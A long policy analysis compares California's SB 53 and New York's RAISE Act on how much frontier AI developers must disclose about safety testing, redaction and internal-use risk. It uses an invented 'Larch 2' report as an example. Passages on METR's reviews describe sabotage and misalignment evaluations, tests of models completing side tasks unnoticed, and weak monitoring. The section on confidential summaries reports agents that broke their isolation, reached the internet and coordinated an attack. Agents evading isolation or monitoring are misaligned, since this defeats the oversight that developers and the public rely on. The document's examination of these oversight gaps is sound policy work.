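The law can reasonably be read to require more than a verdict on each risk. It lists the assessments and their results separately, so a summary of an assessment presumably has to include something beyond the result, most naturally some account of what the testers did. But a developer could probably satisfy this reading by naming the risk and the general kind of test, as in "we assessed cyber risk using automated evaluations". Nothing in the statutes settles how much more detail the developer must give.

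California's legislators knew they were leaving this open. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the near-final bill, says the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". The same analysis says the report must include "the results of any risk assessments", which is more than the law's text requires. A developer that ran forty tests would need a long table to report the results, but could summarise them in a sentence.

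### System cards and best practice

A developer can comply by publishing the required information as part of a larger document, such as the system cards or model cards that companies were already issuing with new models. OpenAI, for example, says it documents its assessments in a "Safety and Security Model Report", its name for the transparency report, and publishes details in system cards "or in other reporting" at launch.

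The rule spares companies from writing the same information twice, but the system card must contain everything required. A 200-page card full of test results would still not meet the requirement if it left out the supported languages.

The main drawback for readers is that required and voluntary material can be mixed together. A developer doesn't have to mark which passages it wrote to satisfy the law or follow a standard order. If next year's card drops a table of test results, readers would have to work out whether the law required that table or the company had included it by choice.

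The Assembly committee noted that model cards "vary widely in detail and depth depending on the developer" and warned that this can create a false impression that some models are inherently safer than others. A company that reports ten worrying results can look worse than a competitor that ran the same tests and reported one. The law requires every large developer to publish some information about its assessments, but it leaves most of this variation in place.

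California's law says a developer is "encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice, according to the codified text reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025). The attorney general can't enforce this provision, and it may even help a developer that discloses little, because it implies that a report can fall below best practice and still be lawful. New York left the provision out, which probably makes no practical difference, since its act doesn't require best practice in these reports either.

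A developer could bind itself to the standard by promising in its framework that its reports will follow best practice, but the law gives it no particular reason to do so.

### Why there may be little to summarise

The summaries cover only assessments that the developer carried out under its own framework, so a developer whose framework requires less testing can comply while reporting less. Suppose two developers release models that are equally good at hacking. If one developer's framework requires week-long attacks on realistic computer networks, with outside experts trying to get the most out of the model, that developer has to summarise a substantial investigation. If the other has promised only to "consider cyber risk, using benchmarks where appropriate", it might have just a single benchmark score to report.

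The limit can also exclude tests that a company did run. Its researchers might try an experimental evaluation that the framework doesn't mention and find that the model does alarmingly well. The company could argue that the report needn't include the result because the test was research, not an assessment under its framework. The ban on misleading statements restricts how far the company could take this argument, particularly if the report described the risk as low.

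xAI's current framework shows how little a company may commit itself to. It promises a full assessment of its frontier models "at least once a year". At other times, including when it releases an updated model, xAI "may" run smaller evaluations. Another passage is stricter and makes evaluations a precondition for any public release. A new xAI model should therefore always come with some evaluation to summarise, but the framework doesn't fix which tests that involves. It says that evaluations "may include" question sets, benchmarks, attempts to break the model's safeguards, and studies of how much the model helps people.

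Thresholds without numbers cause a similar problem. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with publishing fuller frameworks, but says they have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. When a company reports that a model "did not reach our threshold", readers can check the claim only if the company has said what result would have reached it.

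Even a developer with a detailed framework has no duty to describe its test conditions in the report. Neither statute mentions:

- the prompts that testers used
- the tools they gave the model
- the number of attempts they allowed
- the computing budget, which limits how long the model can work on a task
- test-time training, in which testers briefly train the model further on material related to a task while they are testing it

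The required contents don't include anything on elicitation either.

Developers know that these conditions matter. Google DeepMind says it tries to apply "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" in its evaluations. Scaffolding is software built around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks, and inference compute is the computing power the model uses while working. Google also warns that others may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company puts into assessing the risk. But Google doesn't have to disclose in its transparency report how much effort it made.

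The missing information is also not hard to collect. Google says it aims to inform the government if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses a serious risk that the company hasn't dealt with. The information it shares may include "details about the evaluation design, the results, and any robustness tests". To send these details to officials in an emergency, a company must already have them on file.

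### An invented report

The following summary, the model and its developer are all invented. The summary arguably contains everything that either state requires a large frontier developer to disclose about safety testing.

> Before release, we assessed Larch 2 for risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, as our Frontier AI Framework requires. We used automated evaluations and expert review. In our most demanding cyber evaluation, the model had a success rate of 20%. Larch 2 did not reach our threshold for any of these risks. An outside organisation took part in the biological assessment. Our safety committee reviewed the findings and approved the release with the safeguards described in our framework.

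The attorney general might object that "took part" doesn't describe the extent of the outside organisation's role, or that "automated evaluations and expert review" is too vague to count as a summary. The developer would reply that it has covered all four items, and could add that the law doesn't clearly require any figure, so it gave the 20% voluntarily.

A reader of this summary still can't tell:

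- whether the developer tested the final version of Larch 2 or an earlier one
- whether the model's refusals were active during the tests
- what tasks the cyber evaluation contained, how many there were, and how hard they were for a human expert
- which tools, how many attempts and how much computing power the model had
- whether anyone gave it extra training to bring out its abilities
- how people without the model performed on the biological tasks, if the developer tested any
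- what score would have reached the cyber threshold
- who the outside organisation was, what it was allowed to do, and whether it agreed with the conclusion

The only number in the summary, "a success rate of 20%", is less informative than it looks. It could mean that the model succeeded in 20% of its individual attempts. If the model has a 20% chance on each attempt at a task, and the attempts are independent, it has about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of failing ten times in a row, and so about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

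The 20% could also mean that the model had ten attempts at each task and solved 20% of the tasks at least once. If all the tasks were equally hard, its success rate per attempt would then be 1 − 0.8^(1/10), or about 2.2%, which is about a ninth of the rate if the 20% came from single attempts.

Tasks also differ in difficulty. A model might solve the same fifth of the tasks on every attempt and never solve the rest. It would succeed in 20% of single attempts, but with nine more tries at each task it would still solve only 20% of them.

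| What the developer means by "20%" | Success on a single attempt | Success at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of single attempts, with all tasks equally hard | 20% | 89% |
| Share of single attempts, with one task in five always solved and the rest never | 20% on average | 20% |
| Share of tasks solved at least once in ten attempts, with all tasks equally hard | 2.2% | 20% |

If the average success rate per attempt is 20% and attempts at the same task are independent, the share of tasks solved at least once in ten attempts can be anywhere from 20% to 89%. A reader would need the number of attempts and the results for each task to narrow that range.

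Which column matters more depends on the danger. An attacker can keep retrying a break-in, so the figure for ten attempts is closer to the real risk. Someone following a model's instructions for growing a virus may need weeks of laboratory work to tell a good answer from a bad one. Nine wrong answers alongside a right one are a serious obstacle for that person, so the figure for a single attempt is more informative.

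### The case for summaries

Legislators, journalists and customers are more likely to finish a two-page summary than a two-hundred-page technical record, and most of them want to know what the company concluded. The most important test conditions take up so little space that a summary can include them and still be easy to read. The invented developer could have written: "We gave Larch 2, with its refusals removed, a command line and ten attempts at each of 50 tasks. It solved 20% of the tasks at least once, below our threshold of 50%." Those two sentences would answer several of the questions above.

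Security is a better reason to withhold some details. A criminal could reuse a prompt that got a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. Publishing test questions can also spoil the test, since later models may be trained on the questions and score well by giving memorized answers. Disclosing the number of attempts or whether there was a comparison group creates neither problem. Developers can also redact material for security reasons, so a duty to disclose test conditions wouldn't force them to publish dangerous prompts.

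The most common argument is that testing methods change too fast for the law to prescribe them. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader California bill, in 2024, he wrote that "adaptability is critical" in regulating such a young technology, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. In its post on SB 53, Anthropic similarly called for public visibility into safety practices without locking in "specific technical approaches that may not make sense over time", and for "flexible, lightweight requirements" that could adapt as best practice develops.

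This is a strong argument against requiring particular tests. A benchmark written into law in 2025 might be useless by now because every new model gets full marks. It is a much weaker argument against requiring a developer to disclose how it ran the tests it chose, because a company that has to state how many attempts it allowed can still choose that number itself.

Even a list of required details could go out of date, though. When a model works on one task for several days and corrects its own mistakes, the number of attempts matters less and the computing budget matters more. A general duty to state the conditions that materially affected a result would avoid this problem, but it would lead to more argument about what counts as material.

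Anthropic's proposal for a federal law went slightly further than the two states' laws do. It would have required developers to publish documents "summarizing testing, evaluation procedures, results, and mitigations". A developer could still summarize its evaluation procedures vaguely, but it would find it harder to omit them. So at least one large developer thought a flexible law could mention how companies test.

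The summary requirement does make it unlawful for a developer to disclose nothing. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which Newsom convened after his veto, drew a parallel between such reports and the tobacco industry's history of hiding what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. Under a similar rule, a tobacco company that had promised to study the health effects of its cigarettes would have had to publish a summary of its findings, but it could still have left out how many smokers it had studied and for how long.

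## What may be withheld from the public

The invented report on Larch 2 contained no redactions, yet it left out most of what a reader would need to judge the tests. Both laws set conditions for redacting parts of a published document, but almost none for leaving details out from the start. Information about how companies use their own models internally is reported separately, and only to state officials.

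### When a developer may redact

The rules on redaction are nearly identical in the two states. A developer may black out parts of its framework or transparency report if this is "necessary" to protect:

- its trade secrets
- its own cybersecurity
- public safety
- the national security of the United States

It may also redact whatever another federal or state law requires it to keep private, such as classified information.

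The permitted reasons for redaction are broad, but a developer can't redact for any other reason, such as to hide an embarrassing result or avoid a lawsuit. The redaction must also be necessary, not just convenient. If one sentence in a paragraph describes a dangerous laboratory step, the developer can black out that sentence to protect the public, but would struggle to justify removing the whole paragraph. Neither law requires the developer to weigh the harm of publication against the public's interest in knowing, so even a trade secret of modest value qualifies.

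Trade secrets are the most open to interpretation of these grounds, and neither act defines them. Under California's general law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. An original method of training a model to do its best on a test could easily qualify. The number of attempts a tester allowed is much less likely to qualify, since a rival would gain little from knowing it. According to a statement quoted in the California Legislature's analysis, SB 53 would have companies publish their protocols "in redacted form to protect intellectual property", so the bill's backers seem to have expected redaction to be routine.

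A developer that redacts information must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. A note such as "Test prompts, removed for public safety" would probably be enough. "Removed for legal reasons" would give readers almost no idea what is missing, and a developer could defend it only if a fuller description would itself cause harm. The developer must also keep the unredacted information for five years. The statutes don't specify when the five years begin, though the date of publication is the natural reading.

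Developers don't need an official's approval to redact text. Neither law expressly gives the state a right to demand the full text, although earlier bills did. An attorney general who suspected a violation could probably obtain it by subpoena or during a lawsuit, and the duty to keep the unredacted text makes most sense if someone may later ask for it. But the attorney general would first need a reason to investigate, and the best evidence that a redaction was improper may be the redacted text itself.

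### Why leaving something out is easier

The redaction rules apply only to text that a developer has put in a document and then removed. If a summary never mentions the number of attempts, these rules don't require the developer to label or justify the omission, or to keep the figure.

The ban on materially misleading statements is the main limit on what a developer may withhold. A developer that reported a reassuring test result but omitted an alarming result from a better test would be taking a serious legal risk. Leaving the size of a comparison group out of an otherwise accurate summary is much less risky.

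Suppose the developer of Larch 2 wanted to know whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. It recruited 60 people with no laboratory training and gave them two weeks to complete a harmless task that requires some of the same skills. Thirty used Larch 2 with its refusals removed, and the other thirty had only a search engine. Nine in the Larch 2 group succeeded, compared with six in the search engine group. The developer had decided in advance to consider the model dangerous if it doubled the success rate. The rate was 1.5 times as high with Larch 2, so the model stayed below the threshold.

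| Detail of the test | Could the developer publish it safely? | Possible ground for redaction | Could a summary simply omit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty people in each group, with two weeks for the task | Yes | None | Yes |
| Refusals removed from the model | Yes | None | Yes |
| Nine successes against six | Yes | None | Probably, if it says that the result was below the threshold |
| The threshold, a doubling of the success rate | Yes | None | Probably, though New York may require it in the framework |
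| Prompts that drew out the most useful answers | No | Public safety | Yes |
| The laboratory steps where the model helped most | No | Public safety, perhaps national security | Yes |
| A new training method used to bring out the model's knowledge of biology | In outline | Trade secrets | Yes |
| Settings of the isolated network that held the unguarded model | No | Cybersecurity | Yes |

The developer could leave out nearly everything in the table and write, "In a trial with human participants, Larch 2 did not reach our threshold for biological risk."

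The group sizes and the numbers of successes are the most harmless figures in the table to publish, and among the most informative. With groups this small, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 3.7 for the ratio between the two success rates. The trial is therefore compatible with a model that gives novices no help, and also with one that more than triples their chances, which is far above the threshold. A statistician could easily calculate this interval from the group sizes and the numbers of successes, but not from the one-sentence summary. The summary leaves those numbers out, even though the developer would have had no lawful ground for redacting them from a longer report.

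A redacted passage can also tell readers more than a summary that omits the same information. If a developer blacks out the step that a model "helped most with", readers still learn that the model helped. Yet the law requires paperwork when a developer redacts information but not when it leaves the information out.

Some developers will still redact, because they write a full report for their managers or outside reviewers and then cut it down for publication. Redaction may also be more common in frameworks than in transparency reports, because a framework has to cover subjects such as the protection of model weights. A developer that skipped that subject in New York would struggle to argue that it had described its practices "in detail".

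### Redactions in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports are a useful test of how redaction works, because METR has read unredacted versions of some of them and published its opinion. Anthropic issues these reports under its voluntary policy, so the statutory rules on redaction probably don't apply to them, but the reasons it gives for redacting are similar to the statutory grounds.

In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, meaning actions by the model that could contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had removed five passages from the public version and marked each with a footnote. Anthropic gave "intellectual property protection" as the reason for four and public safety for the fifth. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated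 reasons were right, whether the redactions were fair given the public's interest, and whether the hidden text mattered to METR's own disagreements with the report.

METR thought that publishing any of the five withheld passages would have done Anthropic some harm without significantly improving public understanding of the risk, although the company could have released part of one with little harm. One of the four passages withheld as intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. If the law had required the document, Anthropic would have had to show that this passage contained a trade secret, because commercial sensitivity isn't a statutory ground for withholding information.

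The same review mentions problems with tests that Anthropic had described to METR privately but not in its report. An automated scan, which Anthropic used to estimate how far its training rewarded power-seeking, had failed to run on 4% of the training environments. Anthropic checked these by hand, which largely reassured METR. Experiments on whether the model could complete a suspicious side task unnoticed had "some methodological issues", and the published score probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in other experiments. Anthropic had omitted this information from the report rather than blacking it out, and METR didn't assess whether the company should have included it.

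Omission mattered more in Anthropic's broader risk report of February 2026. Anthropic marked one of the report's appendices as redacted in full. METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic did not ask it to comment on any specific redactions in that section, but that the section relied substantially on evidence the public could see only in summary.

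The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. It gave METR the questionnaire privately. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%. Anthropic's system card disclosed that five people had first given higher answers and that the company had followed up with them. It emerged in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, which made the published sentence inaccurate, and METR expected Anthropic to correct it.

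METR considered the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to show that the risk was very low. It agreed with that conclusion only because it had other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use in which no one credibly reported that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

Anthropic's August report has a public and a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions' accounts of how much AI speeds up the company's research. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would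 have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording may have been accurate, but readers probably assumed a figure further from two. The difference matters because the factor of two bears on whether Anthropic's models had reached a warning level. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

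The heaviest redactions were in a separate METR study of the same subject, published on 5 November. METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could list the kinds of material it had seen, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, but couldn't publish the contents. METR acknowledged that the public therefore had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal.

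### METR's October review

A review published on 20 October concerns withheld evidence about a safeguard. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers hadn't intended. The researchers worked only from the internal version of the August report.

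The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

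Someone who read only the public version would therefore probably have been too confident in the monitoring. In March, by contrast, the redacted passages had little influence on METR's conclusions. A reader who knows only that text was redacted can't tell whether it matters to the conclusions.

The October finding has limits as evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and because the examples remain private, outsiders can't judge whether the reviewers read too much into them. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions when Anthropic checked the text. The public learned about the problem because Anthropic agreed to an outside review and let METR publish the criticism. Neither state law requires a developer to do either.

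### Confidential summaries of internal use

The August report mostly covered how Anthropic uses its models internally. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made such assessments public, but amendments instead required developers to send OES confidential summaries, according to the California Legislature's analysis.

Internal use can be riskier than public use. Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that companies often run more advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards. In the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block high-risk cyber activity because it was testing what its agents could do. The agents were supposed to stay isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet and then coordinated the attack.

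Large developers must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule without OES's agreement, so it could give written notice that it will file once a year, though the attorney general might object. In New York, the three-month schedule stays in place if DIGIT refuses a different one.

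A developer must summarise "any" assessments of risks from internal use, so one that carried out none in a given quarter may have nothing to send. Its framework must describe how it assesses these risks, and it must follow that description, but a promise to reassess "when circumstances change" could leave long periods without a filing.

The laws set even fewer requirements for the contents of these summaries than for the transparency report. They don't separately mention results or the role of outside evaluators, and they don't require any testing detail. A developer might write, "We assessed our internal coding agents for loss of control and judged the risk to be low." OES could then know no more than the public about how the company had tested the agents.

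Neither law expressly requires a developer to answer follow-up questions about a summary. New York's comes closer, because each large developer must name a contact person to receive inquiries from DIGIT and other government bodies. DIGIT can also consider requiring more information by regulation.

If a company underestimates a model, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face break-in, its confidential summary to the state will contain the same mistake. An official who could see what the testers tried might notice the problem, but one who sees only the conclusion probably won't.

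### Who may see the filings

California's OES must take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. New York's DIGIT must take "all reasonable precautions" to limit access to authorised staff, which gives it a little more freedom.

The states' rules differ more on sharing summaries of internal use with other parts of government. California's attorney general and OES may send incident reports and reports from whistleblowing employees to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. The provision, reproduced by Counsel Stack, doesn't mention the summaries. A court could conclude that the legislature left them out on purpose, so it is unclear whether OES may share them even with the attorney general, who enforces the act.

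In New York, DIGIT may send incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the attorney general where appropriate. Narayan argues that states could share confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators, without new legislation. The chapter amendment supports at least New York's part in this, because its phrase "other governmental entities" isn't limited to New York agencies. An official in another state could then notice that a company had described the same risk differently in two filings. California's narrower wording could make the exchange one-sided.

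SB 53 exempts the summaries, incident reports and employee reports from California's Public Records Act, so members of the public can't use the Act to obtain them. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that the exemption for incident reports is meant to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety.

New York's exemption appears to contain a drafting error. In the text published by the New York State Senate, it covers reports on internal use "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to file them is in section 1422. California puts the corresponding duty in the same section as the framework and the transparency report. New York moved it to the section on reporting and seems not to have updated the reference. A journalist could argue that the exemption doesn't cover these reports. The argument would probably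 fail, because under the act developers submit them "confidentially", and a court can correct an obvious slip. The legislature could remove the doubt by correcting the section number.

Under these rules, OES also doesn't have to publish how many summaries it has received, which companies sent them or what schedules those companies chose. Its yearly report has to cover only critical safety incidents. A developer that has followed the three-month schedule since SB 53 took effect would have sent OES about three summaries by the start of December 2026, and five large developers on that schedule would have sent about fifteen. New York's first filings aren't due until after the RAISE Act takes effect.

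New York's yearly report could eventually be more useful, because it must include any information that DIGIT considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, as long as publishing it doesn't compromise trade secrets, security or public safety. For example, DIGIT could report how many developers had tested their internal agents with monitoring switched off, without naming the developers.

### How much secrecy is justified

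Details of a company's monitoring are worth protecting, as well as dangerous prompts. A dishonest employee could use a precise description of the monitoring to avoid it, and future models may learn from whatever the company publishes about how it monitors them.

Another argument for withholding information is that it could speed up other AI developers. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic gave this reason for its redactions in METR's November study. If faster progress makes AI more dangerous, the public has an interest in keeping research methods away from rivals. But the same secrecy protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

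The best argument for confidential filings is probably that a company's staff may write more openly about a weakness if journalists, competitors and lawyers won't read the result. Full publication could also discourage a developer from investigating awkward questions, since the laws require summaries only of assessments it carries out. But openness helps only if officials learn enough to act, and the laws largely leave the developer to decide how much to tell them.

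Companies sometimes publish unflattering information about themselves, but readers can't tell from it how much else there was to disclose. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses several such admissions from the August report, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

The case against secrecy is strongest for ordinary testing details, such as the answer choices in Anthropic's survey. It is harder to decide whether companies should disclose monitoring failures. Publishing a particular failure before the company has fixed it could be dangerous, but withholding all of them leaves the public too confident in the monitoring.

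Outside reviewers can reduce this problem. According to GovAI, Anthropic's voluntary rules require an independent third party to review its report on a model if the model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and Anthropic considers the report "significantly redacted". Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold. Reviewers also depend on the company's goodwill. METR acknowledged in its November study that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

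A less demanding safeguard is a statement of whether the redacted material affects a report's conclusions. In a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. For its November review of Anthropic's risk report, METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Such statements let readers know when to be cautious without requiring the company to reveal a secret. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a developer to explain why it removed a passage, but not to say whether the passage would have changed an informed reader's conclusion.

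## Testing detail that earlier drafts required and the final laws dropped

Neither SB 53 nor the final RAISE Act requires developers to keep records of their safety tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. California's legislature approved that requirement in August 2024 as part of SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed. New York's legislature included it in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025.

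The July column in the table combines SB 53 as amended on 8 July 2025 with further changes that the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, accepted for a hearing on 16 July.

| Did the text require this? | SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as amended 5 September 2025 and enacted | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 (S6953-B) | RAISE Act after the chapter amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
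| A description of test procedures | Yes | Yes, "in specific detail" | Not expressly; only how the developer "approaches" assessing risk | Yes, "in detail" | Not expressly; how it "handles" assessing risk, "in detail" |
| Records that let outsiders repeat the tests | Yes | No, but the developer had to state how far outsiders could reproduce its assessments | No | Yes | No |
| Tests that allow for later modification of the model | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
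| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | No | No | No |
| State access to unredacted documents | Yes, on request: safety protocol and audit report | No; only a summary of each audit | No express right | Yes, on request: safety protocol | No express right |

### Records for repeating a test

S6953-B required large developers to record the specific tests and results behind their assessments in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). They had to keep these records for as long as they deployed the model, plus five years. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) has almost identical wording, so New York's sponsors probably borrowed it from California.

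The invented developer of Larch 2 reported only "a success rate of 20%" in its summary of the cyber evaluation. Either bill would have required it to also record the test conditions and the rule for scoring each task. A second tester who had to guess any of these couldn't repeat the procedure.

Repeating a procedure doesn't guarantee the same score. If Larch 2 had an independent 20% chance of solving each of 50 tasks, it would solve ten on average, but any number from about five to fifteen would be unsurprising. A second tester who counted 14 successes would have no reason to dispute the developer's result, but one who counted 30 would have good reason to think that the conditions had differed, and could use the records to look for the difference.

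Both bills required developers to keep the test records only "as and when reasonably possible", and neither required developers to publish them. SB 1047 gave an outside auditor access to whatever unredacted material the audit required. S6953-B did not provide for an auditor, and its clause on access for officials covered the safety protocol but not the test records. New York's attorney general would probably have needed a subpoena or a lawsuit to see those records.

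### Tests of a modified model

Both bills would also have made developers consider what might happen to a model after training. SB 1047 required a detailed account of how the testing procedure "assesses the risks associated with post-training modifications". It defined these modifications broadly, to include extra training, access to tools or data, the removal of safeguards and combination with other software. S6953-B had a similar list and added running the model "with increased computational resources".

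These lists overlap heavily with elicitation, since a tester who removes a model's refusals, gives it tools and lets it work for longer is checking much of what the two bills named. Suppose a model solves 5% of a set of hacking tasks as released, but 40% after someone trains away its refusals and gives it better tools. S6953-B would have required the developer's protocol to describe how its testing covered the second case. The enacted laws let a developer whose framework promises nothing more test only the released form and accurately report the 5%. This difference between the bill and the laws matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't stop people from retraining them.

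Wiener dropped this requirement when he replaced SB 1047 with SB 53. Even the July version of SB 53 only required developers to describe how they decide when their own changes to a model call for new assessments. In a letter that month, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a coalition of trade groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce still warned against making developers "assess and prevent any and all downstream risks" once others can modify their models. That objection is reasonable against an unlimited duty, but much weaker against a duty to test one version of the model without refusals, which a developer can do before release.

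### What the July version of SB 53 would have made public

The July version of SB 53 did not require developers to keep replicable records, but it would have made them publish much more about testing than either enacted law does. They would have had to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" in a safety and security protocol, the forerunner of the frontier AI framework. They would also have had to state how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments, even if the answer was that nobody could.

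The transparency report for each new model would have had to include:

- the results of risk assessments, by the developer or its contractors, and why the evidence led to those results
- whether the model had reached any of the developer's thresholds, and what the developer did about it
- how much time and access each outside assessor had before release, whether it was independent, and any limits the developer placed on its work or on what it could disclose
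- the reasoning behind the decision to release the model, including any limitations in the assessments

Under the enacted law, the developer of Larch 2 could write only that an outside organisation "took part". The July text might have required it to write: "A firm we paid had access to the model for four days. We did not let it test the model without refusals, and it may not publish its findings." A reader who knew this would trust the biological assessment much less.

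The July text also counted a model's first crossing of one of the developer's own danger thresholds as a critical safety incident, which the developer would have had to report to the attorney general within 15 days. The enacted definition leaves this out. A developer may still have to mention such a result in its transparency report, but if it doesn't release the model, the state might learn of the result only from a confidential summary.

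### Audits and access for officials

SB 1047 would have required a yearly audit of whether a developer had met its safety duties. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report and give the attorney general the full version on request. It would also have had to state the requirements in its safety protocol objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them, so a promise to test "at appropriate intervals" would have failed the standard.

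The July version of SB 53 would have required narrower audits. From 2030, an auditor would have checked whether the developer had substantially complied with its own protocol and listed any passages too unclear to check compliance against. That list would have exposed vague promises, but the auditor would not have had to judge whether the tests were good. The attorney general would have received only a "high-level summary", and the public would have received an anonymised account in a yearly report.

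New York's lawmakers had already removed audits from the RAISE Act by then. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was introduced to New York* lists independent audits among the requirements of A6453-A, an earlier print, but S6953-B has none. Open States dates the Senate's "A" print to 3 June 2025 and its "B" print to 9 June, three days before the Senate passed the bill, so lawmakers probably removed the audits in the final days of negotiation. California's committee missed the change. In July it cited the earlier print, called audits "arguably the most significant difference" between the two states' bills, and used New York's example to argue for adding them to SB 53.

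S6953-B would have let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division request a developer's safety protocol and read everything in it except what federal law required the developer to withhold. They could have read trade secrets that the developer hid from the public. The bill would also have forbidden developers to knowingly make materially misleading "omissions" in their documents. The enacted ban mentions only false or misleading statements, although it no longer requires proof that the developer acted knowingly.

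The chapter amendment also added some disclosure about results. S6953-B required developers to publish how they tested but not what they found, and it did not require a transparency report for each model. The final text, as it appears in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires at least a summary of the results, but it no longer requires much of the information the public would need to interpret them.

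### Why California cut back

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 does little to explain why California dropped the requirements for audits and test records. In his veto message, he criticised the bill for choosing which models to cover by their size and cost, which he thought could give the public "a false sense of security", and for applying strict standards regardless of how people used a model. He didn't object to the audits or test records, and he wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted".

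After the veto, Newsom sought advice from a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley. In its June 2025 report, the group endorsed no particular bill but recommended a "trust but verify" approach. It valued transparency but considered it "not sufficient", because developers can disclose only what they know, and they don't fully understand the risks of their own models. It called third-party risk assessment "essential" because thousands of outsiders are willing to look for problems, they bring more varied backgrounds than a company's staff, and they can be independent of the company.

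The group described contractors who test models for a developer as "second-party" evaluators, and argued that a lack of commercial ties helps make assessments trustworthy. The audits in SB 1047 and the July version of SB 53 would have only partly met this standard of independence, since the developer would have hired the auditor.

People who commented on the group's draft warned that AI auditing was immature, with few agreed standards and poor access to models. The Assembly committee accepted this, but it compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams and argued that a legal duty would help an auditing industry grow. It chose a 2030 start date to give the industry time.

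The trade groups wanted far less detail. The Chamber of Commerce coalition argued that a developer shouldn't have to keep using a published method when a better one becomes available. But the July bill already let developers change their methods, under the same 30-day rule as the enacted law. The coalition also compared detailed disclosure of security practices to a bank posting the positions of its cameras online. This is a good argument for keeping network defences secret, but not for withholding ordinary test conditions. Chamber of Progress, another industry association, objected that detailed reports would make companies less competitive and show attackers where a model was vulnerable.

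The coalition proposed that developers rely on existing model cards for the transparency report and provide only "a high-level summary of evaluations" and of any third-party involvement. The enacted law is very close to that proposal.

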